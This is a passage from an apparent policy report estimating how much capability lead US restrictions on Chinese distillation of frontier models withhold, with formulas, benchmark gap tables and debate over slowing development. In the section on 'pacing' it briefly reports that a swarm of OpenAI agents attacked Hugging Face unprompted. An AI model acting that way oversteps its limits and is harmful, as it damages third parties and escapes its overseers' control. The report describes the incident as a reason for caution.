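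The model could make more attempts instead, but the cost depends on how long each attempt is. CNAS contrasts problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve with problems that take 10 million. At DeepSeek's early-2025 price of $1.10 per million tokens, 64 attempts would cost about 70 cents for the shorter problem and $700 for the longer one. For 50,000 problems, the totals would be about $35,000 and $35 million. Losing a teacher would therefore hurt a follower short of chips much more on long tasks.

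Millidge replies that getting the first successes is rarely the bottleneck, and that developers struggle more to build a wide variety of tasks, write checks that the model can't cheat, and keep the training software efficient. That may well be true, but a teacher model can help with the tasks and the checks. Rivals have already had Claude write such tasks, and Lambert says that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set. If tasks are scarcer than solutions, a follower loses more from a cutoff than Millidge's account of the cold start suggests.

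### Teachers that grade the student

Using a teacher as a grader also weakens Millidge's argument, at least in principle. This method suits reinforcement learning because the student still writes every attempt. The teacher's grades are most useful for tasks where no program can check the result, and R1-Zero doesn't show how a follower would manage those tasks alone.

Grading every attempt takes far more access than the early campaigns had. Epoch AI assumes that R1-Zero's training ran for 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 attempts per question, or about 524 million attempts in total. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have covered 0.03 percent of those attempts. If an outside model cost $3 per million tokens read, using it to grade every attempt would have cost about $6 million, six times the estimated cost of the reinforcement learning.

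A follower can save money by buying a limited number of grades from the leader's model and training its own grader on them. Lambert suspects that DeepSeek was doing this or running a small experiment. He considers graders messy and doubts that they add much, and no public experiment shows that a rented grader has greatly improved a frontier model. So far, the use of rented graders is only weak evidence against Millidge's claim that cutting off access would leave reinforcement learning unharmed.

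### How many tokens are enough

Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset used to distill R1 had only about 4 billion. CNAS gives 6.4 billion for the same dataset, citing an earlier Epoch analysis. Both figures multiply DeepSeek's 800,000 examples by an assumed length, which was 8,000 tokens in the earlier analysis and 5,000 in the later one. R1-Zero's answers reached about 8,000 tokens by the end of training. But about 200,000 of the examples came from V3's ordinary post-training and were probably shorter than the reasoning examples, so 6.4 billion may be too high.

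If a follower collects V tokens and needs T, a provider has to block a share of 1 − T/V to leave it with too few. For a follower that collects 150 billion tokens, that share is 97 percent if it needs 4 billion and 96 percent if it needs 6.4 billion. At the top of Lambert's range, the provider would have to block 98 or 99 percent.

These figures combine three competing companies, although each needs its own data. The next table lists them separately, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, and adds Alibaba's larger campaign of summer 2026. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert called ten times that amount "very reasonable", so the table also uses 20 billion and 200 billion tokens as thresholds.

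| Follower | Tokens collected | Block needed if 4 billion suffice | If 20 billion | If 200 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax, February | 130 billion | 97% | 85% | Already below |
| Moonshot, February | 34 billion | 88% | 41% | Already below |
| DeepSeek, February | 1.5 billion | Already below | Already below | Already below |
| Alibaba, summer | 1,510 billion | 99.7% | 99% | 87% |

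An equal share of the February total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set. That is a difference of about one order of magnitude, although CNAS says that even an equal share would exceed the set "by orders of magnitude". DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than the set.

The volumes may also be much too high. With nearly every request, a coding agent sends the conversation so far, including files and test results, so most of the 10,000 tokens per exchange could be text that Claude read rather than wrote. If Claude wrote only 500 new tokens per exchange, MiniMax collected 6.5 billion tokens of Claude's own output. A provider would then need to block only about 38 percent of that output to push MiniMax below 4 billion. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many tokens Claude wrote in each campaign.

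The threshold is probably too low for long agent tasks. Four billion tokens hold 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens, but only 40,000 examples of 100,000 tokens and 400 of 10 million. A student trained on a few hundred long examples will meet many situations that none of them covers. Also, a student that makes the right move 99 percent of the time but can't recover from mistakes will finish a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. It needs examples of recovery, and a strong teacher's outputs contain few of them because the teacher seldom makes mistakes.

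A follower still gains capability below these thresholds. One that gets 2 billion well-chosen tokens instead of 4 billion probably keeps most of the benefit. But the figures show why volume limits do little to protect skill at short reasoning problems. Such limits could do more to protect skill at long tasks, where a follower may need nearly all the outputs it can collect.

### What a follower can use instead

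The easiest replacement is a model whose weights anyone can download, such as R1. A developer running one sees its full reasoning and output probabilities. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distill from. But the follower has to run the model on its own chips, whereas an API uses the leader's. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that distillation at scale already takes a lot of the follower's own computing.

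Open models help some followers more than others. A company such as Xiaomi can learn a lot from stronger Chinese models, so blocking it from Claude may achieve little as long as another Chinese developer gets access and releases a model trained on Claude's outputs. The leading Chinese company has no better domestic model to learn from, but it can still distill from a weaker one and surpass it, as student models sometimes do. In Interconnects, Lambert cites the period when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to distillation from Opus.

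Developers can also distill from their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds distillation throughout this year's training recipes, including self-distillation. According to Interconnects, Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1, probably the Microsoft model that Millidge mentions, by training three specialist models with reinforcement learning and then fine-tuning a single model on their reasoning. Z.ai's GLM-5 also uses distillation between its own stages of training. A developer's own models replace an outside teacher well in fields where the developer can already make progress by itself. They help least in a new field where they solve almost nothing, which is where Lambert thinks a frontier teacher is most valuable. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead.

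Paid experts could fill that gap. Millidge points out that American developers pay data companies billions of dollars for experts' worked solutions, and sees no reason why China, which has plenty of experts, couldn't build the same industry. The industry may be undeveloped there only because distillation is so cheap.

If engineers wrote the coding follower's 300,000 solutions, at two hours each and $20 an hour, the work would cost $12 million, compared with $45,000 to $112,500 for the model's tokens. It would occupy 300 engineers for a year. Alibaba could easily afford that and could finish sooner by hiring more people, though a smaller company would find it harder. The engineers would also write down much less of their reasoning than a model does.

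The public web contains many answers from ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers have published whole datasets of reasoning traces. This material is free, and no provider can withdraw it. But it mostly comes from older models, rarely includes the hidden reasoning, and covers only what users happened to ask. Private conversations suit followers' needs better. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers buying other people's conversations much harder to stop than direct collection. Buying them gets around account bans, but it still depends on someone having access to the leader's model, so the supply would run out if the provider withheld the model from general sale.

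Followers therefore have good substitutes in mathematics and ordinary programming, where strong open models and automatic checks are plentiful, but weaker ones for long agent tasks and new scientific fields. The third premise, that followers lack good substitutes, holds mainly for skills in which the leader is well ahead and results are hard to check.

### Why outsiders cannot settle the question

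The decisive experiment would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. Outsiders lack the developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled answers, which are scattered among several American providers. Cost is another obstacle, and CNAS cites a projection that such training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. The result might also soon be out of date, because followers keep finding new ways to use a teacher model.

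Benchmark scores are a poor measure of how much capability a follower gains from a leader's outputs. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this if technical skills are easier to extract, but Chinese developers may also have chosen to use their limited computing power on skills that customers pay for.

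Trends over time are no clearer. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, uses an Epoch index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the documented campaigns came after the gap had narrowed, and it widened during a year when, according to the agencies, several Chinese companies were distilling American models. That fits badly with the idea that distillation drives Chinese progress, though the gap might have widened even more without distillation. SCSP says the benchmarks can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese companies' own engineering.

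A model's writing can show that its developer used another model's text, but not how much better the model became as a result. Some researchers infer whose outputs a model was trained on from words it uses unusually often. This method suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's data. Lambert explains that Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude because they learned to predict text in which that name often appeared.

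The Chinese developers could measure the gain most easily, since they can train small versions of a model with and without a given dataset before committing to a large run, but they have little reason to publish the results. An American developer could estimate it better than any outsider by taking one of its own half-trained models, fine-tuning a copy on text that an API customer could have obtained, and comparing the two versions after the same reinforcement learning. If the difference were substantial, publishing it would give Congress a much better basis for sanctions than a count of exchanges.

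## How many months the restrictions plausibly withhold

Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold. Converting that saving into months also requires the growth rate of the follower's computing and the share of the saving that the restrictions remove. The result should also fit the observed gap, which researchers measure in two ways.

### Looking backward and looking forward

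The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to match the leader's best model, counted from that model's release. Researchers can measure the backward-looking gap from past scores, but they have to forecast the forward-looking one.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), calculated the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026. K3's preliminary score fell between those of two OpenAI models released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier, which gave a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The best American model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners on April 7. If Moonshot kept improving at its usual pace, it would match Mythos Preview in late December,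 a forward-looking gap of 8.6 months. A trend line through all the leading Chinese models gave a forward-looking gap of 11 months.

Access restrictions delay the day when a follower reaches a given capability. The months they withhold are the difference between two forward-looking gaps, one with the restrictions and one without. Only one of these gaps happens, so the other has to be estimated with a model.

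### The latest measurements

Most of the measurements use Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Fitting all the results together lets researchers compare models that took different tests. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

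Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models covers 2023 to the end of 2025. For 2026, it has compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. NDTV describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes one by Mozilla. An online discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, is about a May 2026 evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center.

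| Comparison | Gap in months |
| --- | --- |
| Chinese and American models on ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models on ECI, from January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Leading Chinese open-weight models, UK study | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Chinese open-weight models, Mozilla | 4 |
| Chinese models, discussion of the CAISI evaluation | About 8 |
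| Kimi K3 on ECI, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The figures for 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months. They don't all compare the same things, since some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and some open-weight models are not Chinese.

Epoch's four-month figure also corresponds to a gap of 8 ECI points, which implies that the American frontier was rising by about 24 points a year, faster than its long-run trend of 14. If Chinese models improved by only 14 points a year, they would need almost seven months to make up the 8 points, so the forward-looking gap would be longer than the headline figure.

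Some people expect the gap to grow. Epoch AI reported in April that Tang Jie of Z.ai had said it may already be widening. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. Ahmed was considering export controls on chips as well as the crackdown on distillation, so not all nine months can be attributed to access restrictions.

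### How the benchmark changes the answer

Kimi K3 was ahead of the American models on some tests and far behind on others. The Decoder reports that K3 ranked first on a benchmark in which people judge web interfaces written by different models, scoring 1,679 against Claude Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, K3 scored about 39 percent, while some American models scored close to 90 percent.

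Moonshot's choice of tests favored K3's strengths. scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks in the announcement. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or advanced mathematics.

The choice of broad index matters just as much. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives agent tasks and short programming problems 58 percent of the weight in its index. On that index, K3 trailed by only 1.2 to 1.6 months, and Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if the trends held, whereas on ECI the trend lines never cross. ECI is better for estimating what restrictions withhold because it adjusts for benchmark difficulty and draws on more kinds of skill. Even so, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* notes a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, compared with four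 on ECI.

A gap in points can also swing widely within weeks. Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 24. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the commentator 佘 (2026) relayed Artificial Analysis' judgment that the model would cut closed models' lead over open ones from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot released its weights. By December 4 it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released new models in the meantime, which presumably explains the wider gap.

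Tests that developers have never seen avoid the problem of models tuned to public benchmarks. One participant in the discussion of the CAISI evaluation read its results as a sign that DeepSeek does worse on private tasks than on public ones. The same person offered a less charitable reading, that the US government found American models do best on tests only the US government can run.

scaling01 suggests that release dates could hide another month of American companies' lead because those companies spend longer on safety testing. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before its release, although that may not have been the final version. Scores also leave out what a model costs to run, though including cost wouldn't obviously make K3 look worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) put K3's cost at $0.94 per task, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04 and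 about half that of Opus 4.8.

### The gap without distillation

All of these measurements describe followers that could get at least some American models' outputs. In its May essay on competition with China, Anthropic came close to estimating how large the gap would be without that access. It thought the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls, compared with "at least several months" today.

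Anthropic did not publish a calculation or divide the gain between the two measures. It was also arguing for both, so it had an interest in a large number. Beren Millidge predicted that followers would be only somewhat worse off without distillation, but did not give a number of months.

### Converting a lost multiplier into months

Effective compute is a developer's computing power adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Suppose a follower's effective compute after t years is m × C × g^t. C is its starting level without distillation, g is the factor by which it grows each year, and m is the compute multiplier from distillation. If restrictions reduce the multiplier from m₀ to m₁, the follower reaches any given level only after growth has made up the difference, which happens when g^t = m₀ / m₁. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

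Months withheld = 12 × ln(m₀ / m₁) / ln(g)

If a follower's effective compute grows tenfold a year, losing a threefold multiplier entirely delays it by 5.7 months, the time that compute takes to triple.

The growth factor is uncertain. Epoch AI's data put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, at 3.4 × 10^24 operations. Kimi K2 Thinking used about 4.2 × 10^24 in November 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used a speculative 1.5 × 10^25 in September 2025. Training compute therefore grew 1.3-fold a year from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2 Thinking and about sevenfold a year from DeepSeek-V3 to Qwen3-Max. Assuming that better methods and data also tripled what each unit of compute achieved each year, effective compute grew roughly 4- to 20-fold a year. The supply of chips is uncertain too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion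 of chips to China through Malaysia.

| Multiplier before and after | Fivefold growth | Tenfold growth | Twentyfold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 3 to 2.5 | 1.4 months | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| From 3 to 2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| From 3 to 1 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| From 2 to 1 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| From 6 to 1 | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

The formula gives sensible results for the current gap. If leader and follower both grow tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power should be 12 months behind. A threefold multiplier reduces that to 6.3 months, which is within the range researchers measured in 2026. With fivefold growth, the gap is 17 months without the multiplier and 9 months with it, and 9 is somewhat too high.

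It also gives a result similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic cites a study estimating that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing as China's AI sector. Without any distillation, an elevenfold disadvantage works out to 12.5 to 18 months. The similarity is weak support, because Anthropic probably reached its range by similar reasoning about computing power. It does suggest that Anthropic's range requires very successful enforcement of both the computing controls and the restrictions on distillation.

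### Which assumptions matter most

The number of months withheld depends most on the multiplier that remains after the restrictions. At tenfold growth, cutting the multiplier from 3 to 2.75 withholds half a month, while cutting it to 1.2 withholds 4.8 months, about ten times as much. Varying the starting multiplier between 2 and 6 changes the months withheld by a factor of 2.6 if the multiplier is lost entirely. Halving the growth factor from ten to five increases the months withheld by only 43 percent.

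Nobody has published a measurement of the remaining multiplier. It depends on how many answers a follower still gets, how well it can use older and weaker teacher models, and how much data it has already saved. The number of blocked accounts doesn't measure any of these.

Chip controls and access restrictions reinforce each other in this formula. A follower whose computing grows more slowly takes longer to make up for losing access to a teacher model, so the same cut in the multiplier from 3 to 2 delays it by three months if its computing grows fivefold a year, rather than two months if it grows tenfold. Anthropic says that a follower needs a minimum amount of computing to distill effectively, so tighter chip controls could also reduce the multiplier.

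The formula assumes that the loss of access takes effect immediately, but a follower keeps the answers it has already collected, so a new restriction may have little effect on its next model and a larger one on the model after that. The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate. If a follower needs fresh answers for every new skill, restrictions may slow its growth, and the delay will lengthen over time. For example, if yearly growth fell from tenfold to eightfold, the follower would be 1.3 months behind its old path after one year and 2.6 months behind after two.

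Progress also comes in discrete releases, and Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for a training run. A follower that misses the deadline for including new data may therefore lose a whole release cycle, while another may be delayed by a month with no visible effect.

Finally, one multiplier can't describe every skill, and it means little for a skill that no available teacher model has. More answers from a weaker model may not help a follower learn that skill at all, even if they save a lot of computing on others.

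### Claude Mythos Preview

The limited release of Mythos Preview should be the best test of near-complete restriction. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161, with a plausible range of 158 to 166. Kimi K3 came out 100 days later with a preliminary score of 155.5, so Chinese developers evidently had not caught up by mid-July.

But for broad ability, the restricted release probably kept outputs of that quality from followers for about two months at most. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale around June 9, 63 days after releasing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored 160, and scaling01 suspects that Anthropic distilled it from the Mythos model. Followers could buy answers at about that level from June, apart from an interruption when the US government ordered Anthropic to limit access.

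It may have withheld more in hacking, since Fable 5 had strong safeguards against cybersecurity requests. This is difficult to check with Moonshot's newest model, K3.1 Pro, which came out 200 days after Mythos Preview. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, so a poor hacking score would show little about what Moonshot was able to build.

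Size could also explain much of Mythos Preview's lead. It reportedly has about 10 trillion parameters, while Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* lists 2.8 trillion for K3. A company with fewer chips would struggle to train and run a model that large even if it had all of Mythos Preview's answers.

The projected wait of 8.6 to 11 months for a Chinese equivalent also falls within Epoch's historical range, which runs up to 14 months and includes periods when OpenAI and Anthropic did far less to stop distillation. The projected wait is 1.6 to 4 months longer than the seven-month average, and that difference includes the effects of the chip shortage, the size of the model and the restricted release.

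### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

US agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. In its October figures, SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 on ECI and K3 at 158. Both scores rose from 160 and 155.5 in July as more results came in, but the gap stayed at about five points. At 14 points a year, that gap equals a little over four months.

If the agencies are right, K3 was trained on some of the leader's answers and still trailed the leader by about the usual amount. This fits Epoch's argument that distillation narrows the gap but doesn't close it. However, Fable 5 had been on sale for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so the comparison can't show what a longer campaign would have achieved.

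American models as a group had much longer to influence K3. If their outputs gave Moonshot a threefold multiplier and perfect restrictions had removed all of it, the formula would move K3's release from July 2026 to between early January and late March 2027. Its backward-looking gap would have been about 10 to 13.5 months instead of 4.4 to 5.3. That would be near the top of Epoch's historical range, so it is believable as an upper limit.

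Moonshot denies that distillation produced K3's improvement. 佘 reports that the company credits its own architecture, including a new optimizer and new forms of attention. These innovations are real, but they don't rule out distillation, because a developer can train a more efficient architecture on another model's answers.

The clearest before-and-after comparison is between K3 and K3.1 Pro. According to 佘, Chinese companies released only their faster, cheaper models for about three months after K3, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagships. Because Anthropic had recently strengthened its defenses, some observers took the lull as proof that Chinese progress had depended on distillation. K3.1 Pro then ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, which 佘 considers the most direct counterexample to that theory.

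Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good counterexample to the claim that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation, but much weaker evidence that the defenses did not hinder Moonshot. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model as K3 with further post-training, so Moonshot did not have to build a new base model without American help. Moonshot also used substantially more computing for reinforcement learning, as Maier points out, and reportedly could still learn from Google's and Meta's models. Without the defenses, K3.1 Pro might have come out in September, or scored higher in October.

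A delay of a month or two would be hard to detect from the scores. The 90 percent confidence interval for K3's preliminary ECI score was 4.3 points wide, equivalent to 3.7 months of progress at the frontier. Researchers would need to follow several companies through several releases to separate a delay that small from noise.

### Weak, moderate and near-complete enforcement

The ranges below are this report's own estimates from the formula, not published findings. The main estimate assumes that distillation starts as a threefold multiplier and that the follower's effective compute grows five- to tenfold a year. The last column keeps the same proportional loss, but its low end assumes a starting multiplier of 2 with tenfold growth, and its high end assumes a starting multiplier of 6 with fivefold growth.

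| Enforcement | What the follower still uses | Multiplier falls from 3 to | Months withheld | Wider range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Nearly all American models, through replacement accounts or another provider | 2.75 or more | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
| Moderate | Saved answers, weaker American models and a reduced supply from the best ones | 2 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 0.6 to 5 |
| Near-complete | Open models, its own models and paid experts | 1.2 to 1.5 | 3.6 to 6.8 | 2.3 to 11 |

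The remaining multipliers are judgments based on the campaigns and the available substitutes. Even under near-complete enforcement, the follower would still get some benefit from those substitutes. If the substitutes were useless for long agent tasks, the loss on those tasks could approach the full 5.7 to 8.2 months.

Enforcement was weak through the summer of 2026, when Alibaba kept distilling Claude after losing its first pool of accounts. Moonshot's switch to different teacher models and an anonymous report of Z.ai's delay suggest that controls had improved by the autumn, but neither shows that any follower lost most of its supply of model outputs. A reasonable guess is that the measures in force in late 2026 withhold about one month of broad capability, perhaps two. Every leading American provider would have to enforce similar controls to reach the near-complete range.

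## What the withheld months are worth if the leading companies slow down

An extra month or two of lead makes little difference to a company that keeps developing at full speed. It matters more to one that plans to slow down, because its lead limits how long it can spend on safety before a rival catches up.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development of frontier models, which they call "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) explains that companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, with outside evaluators checking that they had. Amodei gives two reasons for pacing. The first is that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, and this process could outrun people's ability to control it. The second is that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging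 Face, a platform for sharing models, unprompted. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts Amodei's argument that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. A seven-month lead would then allow them to slow down by at most seven months. If the followers advance mainly by learning from the leader's outputs, a slower leader also slows them, but if they advance on their own, the lead shrinks regardless of the access rules.

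### Homegrown and US-derived capability

In a December 1 post on the forum LessWrong, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap between American and Chinese models would look like if American companies slowed down and China did not. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, reinforcement learning environments bought from vendors, espionage, returning researchers, and the help Chinese engineers get from American models. They single out distillation because it plausibly has a large influence and is easier to fix than the rest.

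Their division is useful, but not everything that comes from the United States slows down when American AI companies do, and API restrictions do not cover all of it. The last two columns below are inferences from how each source works.

| Source of Chinese capability | Slows if US developers slow? | Do API restrictions reduce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic computing, talent and data | No | No |
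| Smuggled chips | No | No |
| Distillation | Yes, after a lag | Yes |
| Purchased training environments | Perhaps, if vendors build them mainly for US developers | No |
| Espionage and returning researchers | Yes, since there are fewer new secrets | No |
| Engineers' use of US models | Yes | Yes, through refusal of service |

A chip smuggled into China trains models just as fast if Anthropic slows down. So a follower could owe most of its capability to the United States and still be barely affected by a slowdown at the leading companies.

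Nobody has measured how large the two parts are. *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (Azhar and Petrovic, 2026) describes a visit by American AI professionals to 14 Chinese laboratories. China had an eighth of the computing that the United States could deploy, which by the usual scaling rules should have put its models more than two years behind, but they were only six to eight months behind. The article attributes this to efficiency, saying that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much from each unit of computing as those rules predict. One good example is a memory-saving technique from DeepSeek that spread through the Chinese industry within a year. But the four-to-sevenfold figure covers everything that the amount of computing doesn't explain, so it includes distillation as well as good engineering. Epoch AI guesses that distillation alone gives a several-fold saving, which could account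 for much of the figure.

Followers also learn from the leader without buying its models' answers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a cycle in which other developers identify a leader's key advance, work out how it was done and build it into their own models. Unlike closing accounts, a slowdown would leave them fewer new advances to copy.

### A year at half speed

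The effect of a slowdown depends on the derived share, d, which is the fraction of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's outputs. Suppose the leader normally makes one month of progress a month, and a follower seven months behind keeps up exactly. The leader then works at half speed for a year, so it makes six months of progress. If the derived share of the follower's progress also drops to half speed and the rest continues as before, the follower's speed is (1 − d) + d/2. If access restrictions block the leader's outputs completely, the follower's speed is 1 − d.

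If d is one third and there are no restrictions, the follower runs at five sixths of its normal speed and makes ten months of progress. It gains four months on the leader, narrowing the gap from seven months to three.

| Share derived from the leader | Access restrictions | Follower's progress in the year | Gap after the year | Follower draws level if the slowdown continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
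| None | No effect | 12 months | 1 month | After 14 months |
| One third | None | 10 months | 3 months | After 21 months |
| One third | Fully effective | 8 months | 5 months | After 42 months |
| Two thirds | None | 8 months | 5 months | After 42 months |
| Two thirds | Fully effective | 4 months | 9 months | Never |

The Substack essay *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress, the United States could slow AI development worldwide on its own, without a treaty. The calculation partly supports this. The follower does slow down, but without restrictions it still gains on the leader unless all of its progress comes from the leader. The essay acknowledges that its argument is speculative and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones, which is the most important missing input to the calculation.

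If the leader runs at half speed for a year, fully effective restrictions add two months to its lead when the derived share is one third, and four months when it is two thirds. At full speed they would add four and eight months, because the leader would produce twice as much new work to withhold. Fully effective restrictions also let the leader slow to the follower's homegrown speed without losing ground. That speed is two thirds of normal if the derived share is one third, and one third of normal if it is two thirds.

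Real restrictions are far from perfect. If they blocked only a quarter of what the follower derives, they would add half a month or one month over the slow year. One third is also the more believable share for distillation alone. Losing it would set a follower back four months in a normal year, near the low end of the estimate for near-complete enforcement. Losing two thirds would set it back eight months, above that estimate's central range.

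The assumption that the follower slows down at once is probably too favorable to the leader. A follower seven months behind can keep learning from models the leader has already released. If this keeps the follower at full speed all year, the gap without restrictions shrinks to one month, whichever share is right, and perfect restrictions are worth four or eight months instead of two or four. The actual result is likely in between, because the follower has less to learn from the leader's existing models as it catches up.

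The gaps in the table are in months of normal progress. The backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leader passed the follower's current level, would miss much of the change. In the case with a one-third share and no restrictions, the leader passed the follower's final level six months earlier, because it was moving at half speed. The backward-looking gap would therefore fall only from seven months to six, even though the leader had lost more than half of its lead in months of normal progress.

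### Whether computing power is a safer lead

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, thinks the United States would do better to rely on its advantage in AI computing than on a few months of research. Parrack puts that advantage at about nine to one and argues that it will last for years. Parrack proposes that companies cap the computing they use for research and continue to sell their models.

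One leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models, because extra computing power speeds up research less than proportionally. An American company that had used up its whole lead could match its rival's research speed with under a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security or customers. Even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China.

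Distillation weakens the first of these advantages much more than the second. If learning from a leader's outputs lets a follower reach a given capability with a third of the computing, a 3.5-fold disadvantage shrinks to about 1.2-fold. This comparison is rough, because saving computing on known skills is different from discovering new ones. But distillation doesn't give China more chips to run its models. Losing some of the research lead therefore weakens Parrack's argument less than Amodei's, although Parrack also calls the lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can take it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secrets. That speed is more plausible for stolen weights than for distillation.

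Parrack's kind of slowdown might even make distillation easier. A company that shifts computing power from research to serving customers has more answers to sell, and the follower can buy some of them.

A national total can also mislead because, as the forecasting group AI Futures Project points out, what counts is how much computing goes into a single project. The group estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, and warned that China could catch up by pooling its chips. Parrack replies that if China put half its computing into research, each American company could match that with a small fraction of its own. But with a nine-to-one American lead, half of China's computing could be 5 percent of the world's, which is a third of Google's share and at least half of OpenAI's. Those company shares come from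 an earlier count, when the American lead was smaller, so American companies may be better off now, but matching a pooled Chinese effort would clearly take a larger share of their computing than Parrack implies.

### Restricting access instead of slowing down

Some American politicians want to keep the lead over China without slowing down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down self-sabotage and adds that China already leads in models anyone can download. For people who hold this view, access restrictions look like an easy substitute for a slowdown, because they hold the follower back and leave the leader's research alone, though they cost the leader some sales. Anthropic came close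 to this position in its May essay. It argued that stopping distillation and tightening chip controls would secure the American lead, but it also thought a secure lead would make safety talks with China more likely to succeed.

Amodei is most worried about the leader's own models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and keeping Moonshot away from GPT would not have stopped them. If restrictions extend Anthropic's lead over Moonshot by two months and Anthropic uses that time to train its next model at full speed, its safety researchers have no more time than before. A ban on Chinese customers also leaves Anthropic still competing with OpenAI and Google. A longer lead does make it easier for a company to stop when something goes wrong, but this helps only if the company is willing to stop.

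### Restricting access before slowing down

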